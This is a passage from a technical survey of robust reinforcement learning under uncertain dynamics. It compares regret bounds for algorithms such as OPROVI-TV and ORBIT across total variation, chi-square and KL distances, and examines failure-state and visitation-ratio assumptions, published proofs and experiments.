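where L is again the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The number of states does not appear. The method also needs the candidates to be closed under the robust Bellman equation, so that applying the equation to one candidate gives another.

Ghosh and colleagues assume that the worst case never leads to a next state that is impossible in training. For total variation distance, this requires an additional assumption. Assuming a failure state would be enough, because the worst case is then equivalent to that of an adversary who adds no new next states. However, excluding new next states does not by itself rule out the earlier hard task with a rarely reached bad state. Their bound for small state spaces has no term that grows exponentially with H, so it can hold only if something else, such as a failure state, rules out that task.

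For small state spaces, Ghosh and colleagues' total variation bound is much weaker than OPROVI-TV's, although they describe their bounds as tight and near-optimal. In the task with 20 steps, 50 states, 4 actions and a radius of 0.1, their bound is 800,000 times as high. Their bound for another measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, falls to zero as the radius does. That cannot be right, because at a radius of zero the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires data.

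The experiments are more encouraging, though they test a simplified version of the algorithm. This version uses neural networks and explores by taking random actions instead of keeping a set of candidates. It acts randomly all the time at first, and 5% of the time after 200 episodes. Ghosh and colleagues trained it for 500 episodes on CartPole. When they changed the pole to between a quarter and twice its normal length, it scored close to the maximum of 500 at every length, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480. It also earned up to five times as much as OPROVI-TV when actions were partly random. That comparison is little evidence of how well OPROVI-TV works on tasks with few states, because CartPole has four continuous readings, which must be rounded to fit in a table. Each result averages only three training runs, and Ghosh and colleagues selected one of the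 algorithm's settings separately for each type of change.

Other work combines a fixed dataset with interaction. Kishan Panaganti, Adam Wierman and Eric Mazumdar developed such a hybrid method, which Ghosh and colleagues compare with their own. Its adversary has no fixed radius but pays a penalty, λ times the distance it moves the dynamics, and the agent maximises the expected return plus this penalty. In the linear case, the total shortfall over K episodes is at most of order

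max(C, 1) · (λ + H) · H√(d³K),

where C measures how well the fixed dataset covers the best policy. The dataset can thus supply experience that the agent would otherwise have to find by exploring.

With a penalty based on total variation distance, an adversary that may move probability to any state gains by moving it away from next states worth more than min V + λ, where min V is the lowest value of any state. The penalised worst case is therefore the training average of min(V, min V + λ). In the example with values 10 and 4, a failure state makes min V = 0, so with λ = 5 the worst case is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. Without a failure state or another way to learn min V, an agent could not calculate this worst case from training data.

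Ghosh and colleagues call their bound better but acknowledge that the two problems are not directly comparable. Even if the bounds are compared directly, theirs is lower only in some cases. If C is 1 and λ is small, it is lower only when min(H, 1/ρ) is below about √d.

### Several agents

In a Markov game, several agents act at the same time. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own rewards. In the robust version, each agent plans for its own worst case. The usual goal is an equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own policy. Regret in a game is usually the total, over all episodes, of how much an agent could have gained by such a change.

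A team of agents can share a single failure state. If two robots carry a load and neither earns anything after they drop it, the dropped load is the worst state for both. Opponents need more than one failure state. If one robot earns r at each step and its competitor earns 1 − r, a state where the first earns nothing for the rest of the episode is the best possible state for the second. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* avoids this conflict by giving each agent its own set of failure states.

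The argument about training data then applies to each agent separately. The first robot's worst case moves probability only to its own failure states, so every other state, including the second robot's failure states, is no more likely than in training. The two robots can therefore learn from the same episodes, even though they plan for different dynamics.

The game is no longer strictly competitive when the robots plan for different dynamics. In any actual episode of 100 steps, their rewards add up to 100. With a radius of 0.1, however, neither robot can have a robust value above 10, so their robust values add up to at most 20. A gain in one robot's robust value need not be a loss for the other.

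Zheng and Lin require the lowest value to be zero for every joint policy. A value of zero at one equilibrium would not be enough, because a fallen robot may earn nothing while its partner ignores it but recover if the partner lifts it up. The partner's decision then matters, so the agents have to learn about the fallen state.

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* includes a proof that requires the failure state to be a possible next state in training. The proof therefore does not cover failure states added by hand, since training never reaches them.

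Adding agents increases the number of episodes needed mainly because it increases the number of joint actions. Five agents with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions, and ten have more than a million. This number replaces A in the regret bound for small state spaces. For a game with 20 steps, 50 states, five agents and a smallest radius of 0.1, the bound corresponds to about 205 million/ε² episodes, compared with 800,000/ε² for one agent. The smallest radius matters because the agent with that radius can have the highest robust values, and so the largest errors. Failure states don't reduce the number of joint actions, since the agents must still learn what each one does in the states they visit.

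## Replacing failure states with a limit on rarely visited states

A fallen robot that can get up again is not in a failure state, so the guarantees for OPROVI-TV do not cover it. The robot can still learn to get up if it falls often enough in training. He and colleagues turned this idea into an assumption that the worst case may make states more likely than they are in the training environment, but only by a limited factor.

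### The visitation ratio

Let dₕ(s) be the probability that a policy is in state s at step h in training, and let qₕ(s) be the same probability under that policy's worst-case dynamics. The visitation ratio is

C = max qₕ(s) / dₕ(s), over all policies, steps h and states s.

The assumption is that C is at most polynomial in H, S and A. When ρ = 0, the two probabilities are equal and C is 1.

The two-state hard task gives a simple example. Suppose that in training the good state leads to the bad one with probability β, and that the radius is again 0.2. At step 2, the agent is in the bad state with probability β in training and β + 0.2 in the worst case. The ratio is therefore 1 + 0.2/β. It is the same at step 3, whatever the agent does in the bad state, and the good state is less likely in the worst case than in training. So for the whole task C = 1 + 0.2/β:

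| Chance of the bad state in training (β) | Visitation ratio (C) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 201 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 215 million |
| 0 | infinite |

In the first row, the agent reaches the bad state in about one episode in ten at step 2 alone, and soon learns which action is better there. In the last two rows, it has no realistic chance of learning this through practice in the training environment.

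### The ORBIT algorithm

ORBIT (online robust Bellman iteration), the algorithm from He and colleagues, plans backwards before each episode using estimates from the records so far, as OPROVI-TV does. For total variation distance it uses the general dual formula, so it has to estimate the lowest value of any state, which OPROVI-TV sets to zero.

To each estimate ORBIT adds the bonus

2H √(2S²ℓ / N) + 1/K,

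where N is the number of earlier visits to the state-action pair at that step and ℓ is a logarithm. It caps the result at H − h + 1, the most the agent can still earn, and plays the action with the highest estimate. The bonus is simpler than OPROVI-TV's, and ORBIT keeps no lower estimates.

The estimate for a state the agent has never visited stays at the cap. If that state is the worst one, ORBIT overestimates the lowest value, and therefore the robust values of its policies, until training reaches the state. The ratio determines how long this takes, but it doesn't appear in the bonus, so ORBIT can run when the ratio is unknown.

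### Why a bounded ratio is enough

The proof first shows that in each episode the policy falls short of the best robust value by at most twice the expected sum of bonuses under its worst-case dynamics. Dong and colleagues' proof failed at this point, because visits under those dynamics are hypothetical and do not raise the visit count N.

A bounded ratio connects the two kinds of visit. A state that the worst case reaches with probability 0.3 has a probability of at least 0.3/C in training, so real visits accumulate at no less than 1/C times the hypothetical rate. The sum of 1/N over real visits is of order HSA, up to logarithms, so over hypothetical visits it is at most C times that. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 1/√N over K episodes of H hypothetical steps is then at most of order

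√(KH × C·HSA) = √(C·H²SAK).

Multiplying by HS, the size of the bonus, gives a regret of at most order

√(C·H⁴S³AK) + C·H²S²A.

The second term covers the early episodes, before the agent has visited each pair often enough for the argument to apply. Finding an ε-optimal policy takes at most on the order of C·H⁴S³A/ε² episodes.

For the earlier example with 20 steps, 50 states and 4 actions, this bound is 80 billion × C/ε² episodes, compared with 800,000/ε² for OPROVI-TV at a radius of 0.1. Much of this gap comes from ORBIT's cruder bonus and analysis, since ORBIT's bound is 50,000 times as high even at a radius of zero, where C is 1 and both algorithms solve the same ordinary problem.

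The radius affects the bound only through C, which in the two-state example is 1 + ρ/β. A larger radius therefore makes learning harder, whereas with a failure state it makes learning easier.

### No algorithm can avoid the ratio

He and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a two-step task. In training, the agent reaches a poor state with probability p, whatever its first action, and otherwise reaches a good state with reward 1. In the poor state it chooses among A actions with noisy rewards, whose averages differ by a small amount Δ. The worst case raises the probability of the poor state from p to a higher p′, so C = p′/p.

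In K episodes, the agent visits the poor state about Kp times, or Kp/A times per action. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent can't reliably detect differences smaller than about √(A/(Kp)). Suppose Δ is about that size. The agent then often prefers a wrong action, which costs it p′Δ in robust value each time. Over K episodes, the loss is of order

K · p′ · √(A/(Kp)) = √(p′ · C · A · K).

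He et al. state the lower bound on regret as order √(CK), so it grows at the same rate as the upper bound in both C and K. The two bounds still differ by a large factor that depends on the numbers of steps and states.

To obtain exponentially hard tasks, He and colleagues set the radius to ½ and p to 1/(2²ᴬ⁺¹ − 2), which makes the ratio C exactly 2²ᴬ and the regret at least of order 2ᴬ√K. With ten actions, C is about a million, and the agent reaches the poor state about once in two million episodes. The tasks are hard because the agent rarely reaches this state. The number of actions appears in the exponent only because they chose p to depend on it, and a task with two actions and the same p would have the same ratio.

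### Penalising distance instead of capping it

ORBIT also has a version for penalised robust problems, like the one that Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar's hybrid method addresses. The adversary again incurs a penalty of λ times the distance it moves the dynamics. For total variation distance, the worst-case value is the average of min(V, min V + λ) under the training dynamics.

This adversary moves either all the probability of a next state or none of it. Suppose a step leaves the robot steady (value 10) with probability 0.9 and on the floor (value 4, the lowest of any state) with probability 0.1. Replacing a steady outcome with a fall lowers the value by 6. With λ = 5, that drop exceeds the penalty, so the adversary makes the robot fall every time, and the worst case, including the penalty, is 0.9 × (4 + 5) + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. With λ = 7, the penalty exceeds the drop, so the adversary changes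 nothing and the value is 9.4, the same as in training.

The first of these penalties raises the chance of a fall tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, while a cap with a radius of 0.2 would raise it threefold, to 0.3. A penalised problem can therefore have a much higher visitation ratio than a capped one.

The formula is easier to compute because it has no threshold η to optimise. In the proof, the estimates also no longer have to be accurate for many values of η at once, which lowers the regret bound to order √(C·H⁴S²AK), plus a term that grows with K only through logarithms. For 50 states and a given C, this means 50 times fewer episodes. The lower bound is again of order √(CK).

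### Experiments

He and colleagues first tested whether a higher ratio makes learning harder. In their toy problem, an episode lasts three steps and the agent has ten actions. With probability β, the first step leads to a state where the choice of action matters. Otherwise, it leads to a branch that gives a reward of ½. In the state where the choice matters, one action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and each of the other nine does so with probability ½.

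The radius is ⅓, so in the worst case the agent reaches this state with probability β + ⅓, and the two chances of a reward fall to ½ and 1/6. The best robust value is ½ for every β, and a wrong action lowers it by (β + ⅓)/3, or about 0.11 when β is small. He and colleagues calculate a visitation ratio of 3 + 1/β.

They trained ORBIT for 1,000 episodes, repeated this 50 times, and tested the policies under the worst-case dynamics. As β fell and the ratio rose, the policies fell further short of the best value, as one would expect from the number of visits to the important state. At β = 0.1, where the ratio is 13, the agent reaches that state about 100 times, or ten times per action. At β = 0.01, where the ratio is 103, it tries each action only about once.

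The second problem is a simulated task much like Liu and Xu's five-state task, with a cautious route that gives small rewards. As in their test, after training, a fraction q of the first-step transitions to the goal lead to a failure state instead. All the robust policies, both capped and penalised, beat the non-robust one once q exceeded 0.6.

Assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, aiming for the goal earns 0.112 + (1 − q) in expectation and the most cautious choice earns 0.424 + 0.2(1 − q), so the crossover is at q = 0.61. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can remove every first-step transition to the goal, so the robust agent makes the most cautious choice. When the task hasn't changed, it therefore earns 0.624 instead of 1.112.

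The third test used Frozen Lake, a standard benchmark in which an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid without falling into holes. In training, moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and sideways otherwise. An episode lasted 25 steps, and the agent earned a reward of 1 only if it ended at the goal. He et al. trained the agents for 1,000 episodes, then tested them with their chosen direction reversed with a probability between 0 and 0.3. The robust versions beat the non-robust one in most cases, even though a reversed move often leads to a square that the same action could not reach in training.

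He and colleagues describe only the goal as absorbing. However, they used the default map from a standard software library. In the version documented in the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, moving into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0, which effectively makes the hole a failure state. Ghosh and colleagues, who also tested on Frozen Lake, likewise describe the holes as terminal.

The simulated task also has a failure state, so neither test shows that ORBIT works without one, which is its main theoretical advantage. The tests compare ORBIT only with a non-robust algorithm, although OPROVI-TV's assumption would also hold in both.

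The Frozen Lake experiments also barely test the proven guarantee. With 16 states, 25 steps and 1,000 episodes, the bonus in the proof would be roughly 6,000/√N, which would keep every estimate at its cap throughout training. For total variation distance, He and colleagues replaced this constant with 0.001. They also pooled the counts from different steps, which is reasonable because the lake's dynamics do not change during an episode.

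### What the condition requires

The visitation ratio can be small in tasks where every state allows recovery, so assuming a bounded ratio covers many problems that failure-state assumptions exclude. This assumption also gives guarantees for two other measures of distance, for which failure states do not solve the problem. However, it excludes some tasks that failure-state assumptions allow. If training never reaches a task's failure state but the worst case does, C is infinite. OPROVI-TV can still learn such a task because the agent has nothing to decide in the failure state.

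The definition could exclude states where no decision matters. In the toy problem, the ratio of 103 at β = 0.01 comes from the final state that gives no reward. The ratio is only about 34 in the state where the agent has to choose well.

The condition is also strict because it applies to every policy separately, although He et al. note that ORBIT needs it only for deterministic policies. If the robot never stumbles in training while standing still, but would stumble one time in ten in the worst case, C is infinite. This is true even if the robot often stumbles when it walks and could learn from those stumbles how to recover.

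If the adversary may use any next state, the condition is even stricter. From every state, the adversary can send the agent to the state with the lowest value with probability at least ρ. A ratio of C therefore requires every policy to reach its own worst states in training with probability at least ρ/C at every step after the first. With ρ = 0.1 and C = 100, the most careful walker would have to be in such a state at step 2 in at least one episode in a thousand.

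The formal definition of distance by He and colleagues avoids this by allowing only next states that are possible in training, and their ratio for the toy problem counts only shifts that meet this restriction. ORBIT's formula, however, uses the lowest value over all states, which can correspond to a stronger adversary than the definition allows.

Ghosh and colleagues object that nobody can know beforehand whether the ratio is bounded, because it depends on the unknown training dynamics. Collecting data doesn't fully solve this problem. If the two-state agent has not seen the bad state in 1,000 episodes, β could be 0.0001 and the ratio 2,001, or β could be 0 and the ratio infinite. ORBIT would behave the same way in both cases, and its user would not know whether more training would help.

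Some later work assumes both failure states and a limit on rarely visited states. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) compares worst-case and training visits for each agent, and its guarantee for total variation distance also requires failure states.

### Other conditions on exploration

Wang and Zou, and Badrinath and Kalathil, assume a policy that explores well. In one respect this is less demanding than assuming a bounded ratio, because a single policy that keeps walking could provide data on stumbling for the robot that stands still. But someone has to find such a policy, and in an unknown environment that is most of the exploration problem. ORBIT does its own exploring instead of assuming that such a policy is available.

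Some offline methods need data only on the states that the best robust policy would reach at deployment, whereas the visitation ratio takes every policy into account. An interactive learner needs this broader condition because it does not know in advance which policies it will try. With an offline dataset, an engineer can at least count the records for each state.

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a reachability condition for games in which two players act at the same time. For every relevant pair of a state and a joint action, some joint strategy must reach that pair with probability at least p_reach. During training, one learner controls both players. It treats each pair as unknown until the pair has been visited enough times, and plans its episodes to reach unknown pairs. The number of episodes it needs grows as 1/p_reach.

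This approach would suit the robot that can stand still, because the learner would deliberately practise stumbling. In one of He and Parker's test games, where rewards come late, directed exploration needed 43 million episodes, compared with 730 million for random actions. However, their uncertainty set represents only estimation error and shrinks as data accumulate, so the guarantee does not cover changes in dynamics at deployment. Data on every state-action pair would still help with that problem, because a planner could use them much like samples from a generative model.

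Unlike the visitation ratio, p_reach can be calculated before training, because He and Parker assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible. But the definition has to be very cautious. p_reach is the lowest probability of reaching a pair under any dynamics with the same possible transitions, including dynamics that make some of those transitions very unlikely. If the agent can reach a state only through one chance event, with no second try, p_reach is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

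## Why the argument depends on total variation distance

Moving a given amount of probability adds the same amount to the total variation distance whichever state receives it, so the adversary sends everything it moves to the worst state, such as a failure state. Two other common measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence and chi-square divergence, depend on how much each probability changes relative to its training value, so the adversary has reason to spread its changes over several states.

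### Two other measures of distance

Let P⁰ be the training distribution over next states and P another distribution. The two divergences are

KL(P, P⁰) = Σ P(s′) ln(P(s′) / P⁰(s′)),

χ²(P, P⁰) = Σ (P(s′) − P⁰(s′))² / P⁰(s′), both summed over all states s′.

Both are zero when P equals P⁰ and infinite if P gives any probability to a state that has none under P⁰. Every distribution in an uncertainty set with a finite radius therefore gives zero probability to such states, so the adversary cannot send the agent to a failure state that is unreachable in training.

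In the earlier example, an action led to states worth 10, 4 and 0 with training probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the third was a failure state. With a radius of 0.2, the total variation adversary moved 0.2 of the probability to the failure state. The chi-square adversary can only shift probability between the first two states. It raises the probability of the state worth 4 from 0.4 to 0.62, which gives a worst case of 6.29. The KL adversary raises it to 0.71, which gives 5.72. Both adversaries make an ordinary state, where the agent may have to choose well, more likely than in training.

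Making the failure state reachable does not restore the argument. Suppose the training probabilities are 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. A total variation adversary would still move 0.2 of probability to the failure state and leave the probability of the state worth 4 unchanged. The chi-square adversary does the most damage by raising the probability of every state with a below-average value. Each increase is proportional to the state's training probability and to how far its value is below the average. The failure state's probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.02, while that of the state worth 4 rises from 0.39 to 0.60. The KL adversary also raises the probabilities of several low-value states at once, because it multiplies each training probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the state's value.

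### How much more likely a rare state can become

Suppose a state has training probability p and the adversary wants to raise it to p′. Under either divergence, the cheapest way is to lower all other probabilities by the same proportion. The chi-square divergence is then

(p′ − p)²/p + (p′ − p)²/(1 − p) = (p′ − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to the radius ρ gives

p′ = p + √(ρp(1 − p)),

which is about p + √(ρp) for a rare state. For KL divergence, p′ solves

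p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) = ρ.

This has no simple solution, but when p is tiny the largest part of the left side is p′ ln(1/p), so p′ is somewhat more than ρ/ln(1/p). Under total variation distance, p′ is simply p + ρ. With a radius of 0.1, the results are:

| Distance | p′ if p = ½ | p′ if p = one in a million | Increase for the rare state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 60% | 10% | 100,000-fold |
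| Chi-square | 66% | 0.03% | 320-fold |
| Kullback–Leibler | 72% | 1.2% | 12,000-fold |

At the same radius, the adversary's strength depends on which distance is used. The total variation adversary is the weakest of the three for a fair coin but by far the strongest for a rare state.

The chi-square adversary's p′ also shrinks much faster than the KL adversary's as the state becomes rarer. If p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the chi-square adversary's p′ falls a thousandfold, while the KL adversary's falls only from 1.2% to 0.5% because the logarithm of 1/p doubles.

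### What the agent loses before it first sees the state

Suppose the rare state offers two actions, one of which gives one more unit of reward than the other, and the agent does not know which. The agent needs 1/p episodes on average to reach the state once in training. Until then, a wrong choice there reduces robust value by p′ per episode, or p′/p in total. This ratio is the increase in the last column of the table, so the agent can lose about 100,000 units under total variation distance, 12,000 under KL divergence and 320 under chi-square divergence. Every learner loses at least half as much in one of the two versions, by the same argument as for the hard task with two versions.

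An engineer who will accept a shortfall of ε can ignore any state with p′ below ε. Under chi-square divergence, a state that still matters must have p of at least about ε²/ρ, so the agent reaches it within about ρ/ε² episodes on average. This is no worse than the number of episodes learning usually takes, which also grows as 1/ε². Under KL divergence, the wait can grow exponentially with ρ/ε. With ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the rarest state that matters takes about 1,200 episodes to reach under chi-square divergence and 6 million under KL divergence. Halving ε raises these numbers to 4,400 and 263 billion. Under total variation distance, the wait has no limit, since p′ is at least 0.1 however rare the state is in training.

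### Algorithms for the two divergences

Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT* (2026), present algorithms for both divergences that need neither a failure state nor a bounded visitation ratio. They work much like OPROVI-TV, and the main change is in the worst-case formula. For chi-square divergence it is

max { E[min(V, η)] − √(ρ · Var[min(V, η)]) }, with the maximum over η from 0 to H,

where the expectation and variance are under the training dynamics. In the first example above, η = 10 gives 7.6 − √(0.2 × 8.64) = 6.29, as before. For KL divergence the formula is

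max { −ν ln E[exp(−V/ν)] − νρ }, with the maximum over positive ν.

Neither formula contains min V, the lowest value of any state, so the agent can estimate one step of the worst case from training data without knowing anything about states that the action never leads to. Under total variation distance, this required a failure state.

For chi-square divergence, Ghosh and colleagues give a regret of at most order

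√(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK),

which corresponds to 35 million/ε² episodes for the usual example with 20 steps, 50 states, 4 actions and a radius of 0.1. For KL divergence they give

√(H⁴ exp(2H²) SAK / (P_min ρ²)),

where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability in training. With 20 steps, the exponential factor alone makes the number of episodes exceed 10³⁴⁷.

They tested the algorithms on a four-by-four Frozen Lake and on the Gambler's problem, in which a player bets on tosses of a biased coin until reaching a target or going broke. Episodes lasted 40 or 80 steps, and the radius was 0.05 for chi-square and 0.1 for KL. Across 2,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs, their algorithms had lower robust regret than both ORBIT and the non-robust UCB-VI.

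These tests provide little evidence about rare states, because every bet in the Gambler's problem uses the same coin, so both outcomes should turn up early in training. They also provide little evidence about the bounds. The KL bonus in the proof is about 2H/(ρ√(N · P_min)), leaving out a constant and a logarithm, where N is the number of earlier visits. With 40 steps, this bonus would keep an action's estimate at the cap until the agent had tried that action at least 400 times in the same state at the same step.

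### Rare states still matter under Kullback–Leibler divergence

In an earlier version of the paper, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that chi-square and KL sets "are not affected by rarely visited states". The table above supports this for chi-square divergence with a single rare step, but not for KL divergence, where the same difficulty appears in the bound as the factor 1/P_min. The published version omits the remark and attributes the factor to the "genuine difficulty" of protecting against shifts towards very unlikely states.

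Some such factor is necessary. Suppose the agent plays K episodes and reaches the rare state with probability 1/K in training. It has a 37% chance of never seeing the state, while the worst case leads there with probability above ρ/ln K. The regret in one of the two versions is therefore at least of order ρK/ln K, which is almost proportional to K. No algorithm can guarantee regret of order √K under KL divergence unless something limits how small the transition probabilities can be.

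Ghosh and colleagues also state a lower bound for KL divergence, but they give it in two inconsistent forms. The bound in their theorem has a denominator of 1 − P_min, which is close to 1 when P_min is small, while the bound in their summary table has a denominator of P_min. The proof, which is in the earlier version of the paper, gives the important state a training probability of 1 − P_min. That state is common when P_min is small, so the proof does not support the form in the table. Both forms also grow without limit as ρ approaches zero, although the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A single rare state does justify the factor 1/P_min, up to logarithmic factors, but the regret is then proportional to ρ instead of 1/ρ.

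The chi-square lower bound has similar problems. It matches the upper bound, √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK), but near ρ = 0 it exceeds the regret of order √(H³SAK) that UCB-VI achieves on every ordinary task. In the proof, S is the number of tasks compared, and each task has only three states, so the proof cannot show how difficulty grows with the number of states.

### The radius that the exponential tasks need

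He and colleagues state that, under all three distances, there are tasks with a visitation ratio of 2²ᴬ and a regret of at least order 2ᴬ√K. For chi-square divergence, this lower bound is consistent with an upper bound that contains no visitation ratio, although the two seem to conflict until one checks the radius.

The total variation version raises the probability of a poor state from about 1/2²ᴬ⁺¹ to just over ½. A chi-square adversary needs a radius of about 1/(4p) to raise a tiny probability p by ½. Here that is 2²ᴬ⁻¹, or about 524,000 with ten actions. A KL adversary needs a radius of about ½ ln(1/p) − ln 2, which is only 6.6 in the same case.

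If the chi-square radius stays fixed, this kind of task is not exponentially hard. The calculation in the previous section gave a loss of order √(p′CAK), where C = p′/p is the visitation ratio. Under chi-square divergence, p′C = (p′)²/p is about ρ for a rare state, so the loss is of order √(ρAK) no matter how small p is. If the radius grows to 2²ᴬ⁻¹, the factor √(1 + ρ) in the upper bound also grows as 2ᴬ. The two results are therefore consistent for a single rare step.

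The visitation ratio overstates the difficulty of such a task. When p is one in a million and ρ = 0.1, the ratio is about 320, and it grows without limit as p shrinks. But p′ is only 0.03% in this example and also shrinks with p, so the agent's possible loss shrinks as well.

### Chains of unlikely steps

A single rare step is the easiest case for the chi-square bound. In a longer task, the agent may reach an important state only if L unlikely events happen in a row, and the adversary can make each one more likely.

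Suppose each event has a small training probability p, so that the agent reaches the state with probability q = pᴸ. The worst case raises each p to about √(ρp), and the state's probability to

(ρp)^(L/2) = ρ^(L/2) · √q.

A wrong choice there can therefore cause a loss of about ρ^(L/2)/√q in the 1/q episodes before the first visit. When ρ is above 1, this loss grows exponentially with L. For example, with ρ = 4, the loss from ten such steps is about 512 times the loss from one step with the same overall probability q. When ρ is below 1, a chain of very rare steps causes a smaller loss than a single rare step.

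Chains of moderately likely steps are a problem at any radius. The formula for p′ reaches 1 when p = 1/(1 + ρ), so the adversary can raise the probability of any event at least this likely to 1. With ρ = 1, it can make a fair coin land heads every time.

Consider a 62-step task that starts with 60 tosses of a fair coin. The agent earns nothing while the coin lands heads. The first tails sends it to a safe state, which earns 1 at every remaining step. If all 60 tosses land heads, the agent must choose between two actions. One leads to the safe state for the last step and the other to a state that earns nothing, but the agent does not know which is which.

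With a chi-square radius of 1, the worst case is 60 heads in a row, because heads always leads to a lower value than tails. The adversary cannot change the result of the final choice, because in training each action leads to one state with certainty, so the robust value is 1 with the right action and 0 with the wrong one. In training, the agent faces this choice about once in 10¹⁸ episodes. Until it does, no learner can guarantee an average shortfall below ½ in both versions of the task.

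The published chi-square bound contradicts this. The task has 63 states and 2 actions, so for ε = 0.1 the bound is about 370 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. After that many episodes, the agent has about a one in three million chance of having faced the choice. Constants and logarithms cannot account for the difference in longer tasks, because the bound grows polynomially with the number of tosses, while the required number of episodes doubles with each toss. The bound could hold only if its hidden constant grew exponentially with H.

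Smaller radii only require longer chains. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can make an event with a training probability of 0.91 certain. In training, the agent reaches the end of a chain of 100 such events about once in 14,000 episodes, and of 300 about once in 2.6 trillion. The visitation ratio for a chain of length L is (1 + ρ)ᴸ. The warning of He and colleagues is therefore right for chi-square divergence even at a small fixed radius, although demonstrating it takes a long chain instead of one rare step.

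The coin task also has a failure state, because the state after the wrong action earns nothing and the agent cannot leave it. Under total variation distance, the adversary would send the agent straight there, and OPROVI-TV's guarantee would apply. Under chi-square divergence, the adversary cannot send the agent there from the coin tosses, so the adversary makes the whole chain likely instead.

### Where the chi-square proof fails

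Ghosh and colleagues try to bound the gap between the upper and lower estimates, as in the proof for OPROVI-TV. But without a failure state, the gap at one step depends on the average gap at the next step under the worst-case dynamics, where the agent's visits to states are hypothetical.

The proof avoids this by replacing the gap at the next step with the upper estimate alone. The two differ by the lower estimate, which the proof then treats as random noise that averages out over many episodes. But the lower estimate is never negative, so it adds up. If the agent learns well and the lower estimates approach the true robust values, their sum grows in proportion to K.

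Two other steps fail. One part of the bonus is proportional to H²S/√N, but the proof sums it as if it shrank as 1/N. Its true sum is of order √ρ · H³S√(SAK), which for the usual example is about 300 times the stated regret. The whole bonus is also proportional to √ρ, so it vanishes as the radius approaches zero, but the error in estimating an average from samples does not. The upper estimates can then be too low, and the agent may stop exploring too early.

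Chains are also a problem under KL divergence, where the adversary can make an event certain if its probability is at least e^(−ρ). The agent may then need about e^(ρL) episodes to reach the end of a chain of L events. Some exponential dependence on the length of the task is therefore unavoidable, but the factor exp(2H²) is far larger than this example requires. The factor is this large because the proof multiplies the gap by an exponential factor at every step.

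### A penalty that keeps rare states rare

The result is more favourable in the penalised version of the problem. He and colleagues also analyse this version for KL divergence, and their guarantee does not need a smallest transition probability. With a penalty of λ times the divergence, the worst-case value of the next state is

−λ ln E[exp(−V/λ)].

Applying this formula backwards over a whole episode shows why rare states are less of a problem. The factors by which the adversary changes the probabilities along a path combine into

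exp((V₁ − R)/λ),

where V₁ is the policy's penalised value at the start and R is the total reward along the path. Since V₁ is at most H and R is at least 0, no path can become more than e^(H/λ) times as likely as in training, however many steps it has. The visitation ratio is therefore at most e^(H/λ).

In the coin task with λ = 62, the number of steps, this limit is about 2.7. Sixty heads in a row would remain almost as unlikely as in training, and the agent could safely ignore the final choice. With λ = 1, the limit is e⁶², which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Learning is easier with a large penalty because very unlikely events are assumed to stay very unlikely at deployment, so the agent doesn't learn how to handle them.

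## Where the assumption fits real tasks and where it does not

When uncertainty is measured by total variation distance and the task has a failure state, an agent can learn a robust policy efficiently through interaction alone. How useful this is depends on how many real tasks have such a state and whether a sudden move into it resembles what can go wrong at deployment.

### Tasks with a natural failure state

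Panaganti and colleagues call the failure state "not a very restrictive assumption" because most systems, simulated or real, can break down permanently. Qu and colleagues call it mild for the same reason, and both give a fallen robot as an example.

Games fit the assumption even better because their rules define when they end. In CartPole, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole tips too far, and in Frozen Lake, falling into a hole ends the game. Changing the wind or friction cannot restart a finished game. The assumption also fits cancer treatment, which Liu and Xu mention, because patients may die during treatment.

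Lu and colleagues also cite tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. Such a task has vanishing minimal value if there is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal in time. In a maze with a limit of 50 moves, for example, a room 60 moves from the exit has a value of zero whatever the agent does.

Sparse rewards alone are not enough, though. Suppose the hard two-state task gave a reward of 1 only for being in the good state at the last step. With the earlier numbers, the good state would be worth 0.8 at step 2, and the bad state 0.7 with the better action and 0.1 with the worse one. The robust value of the whole episode would be

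0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78 with the better action,

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 with the worse one.

The difference is 0.12, exactly as before, and training still never shows which action is better.

### A warehouse with an emergency state

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues apply OPROVI-TV to managing a warehouse's stock when future demand may differ from the demand seen in training. The state is the stock level, which is negative when customers are waiting for goods. In each period the firm chooses how much to order, the goods arrive, and demand reduces the stock. The firm pays a fixed charge if it orders anything, a holding cost for each unit left over, and a backlog cost for each unit it owes.

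If the backlog exceeds a threshold, the warehouse enters an emergency state, where it stays until the end of the planning period and pays the maximum cost at every step. The reward is 1 minus the cost divided by this maximum, so the emergency state always earns zero and is a failure state.

Suppose the warehouse holds up to 10 units, the backlog threshold is 5, and the firm can order up to 10 units a month. Demand can reach 10 but is always 4 in training. Ordering costs 2, holding costs 1 per unit and backlog costs 4 per unit. By the formula of Lu and colleagues, the maximum cost is

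2 + 1 × 10 + 4 × (10 + 5) = 72.

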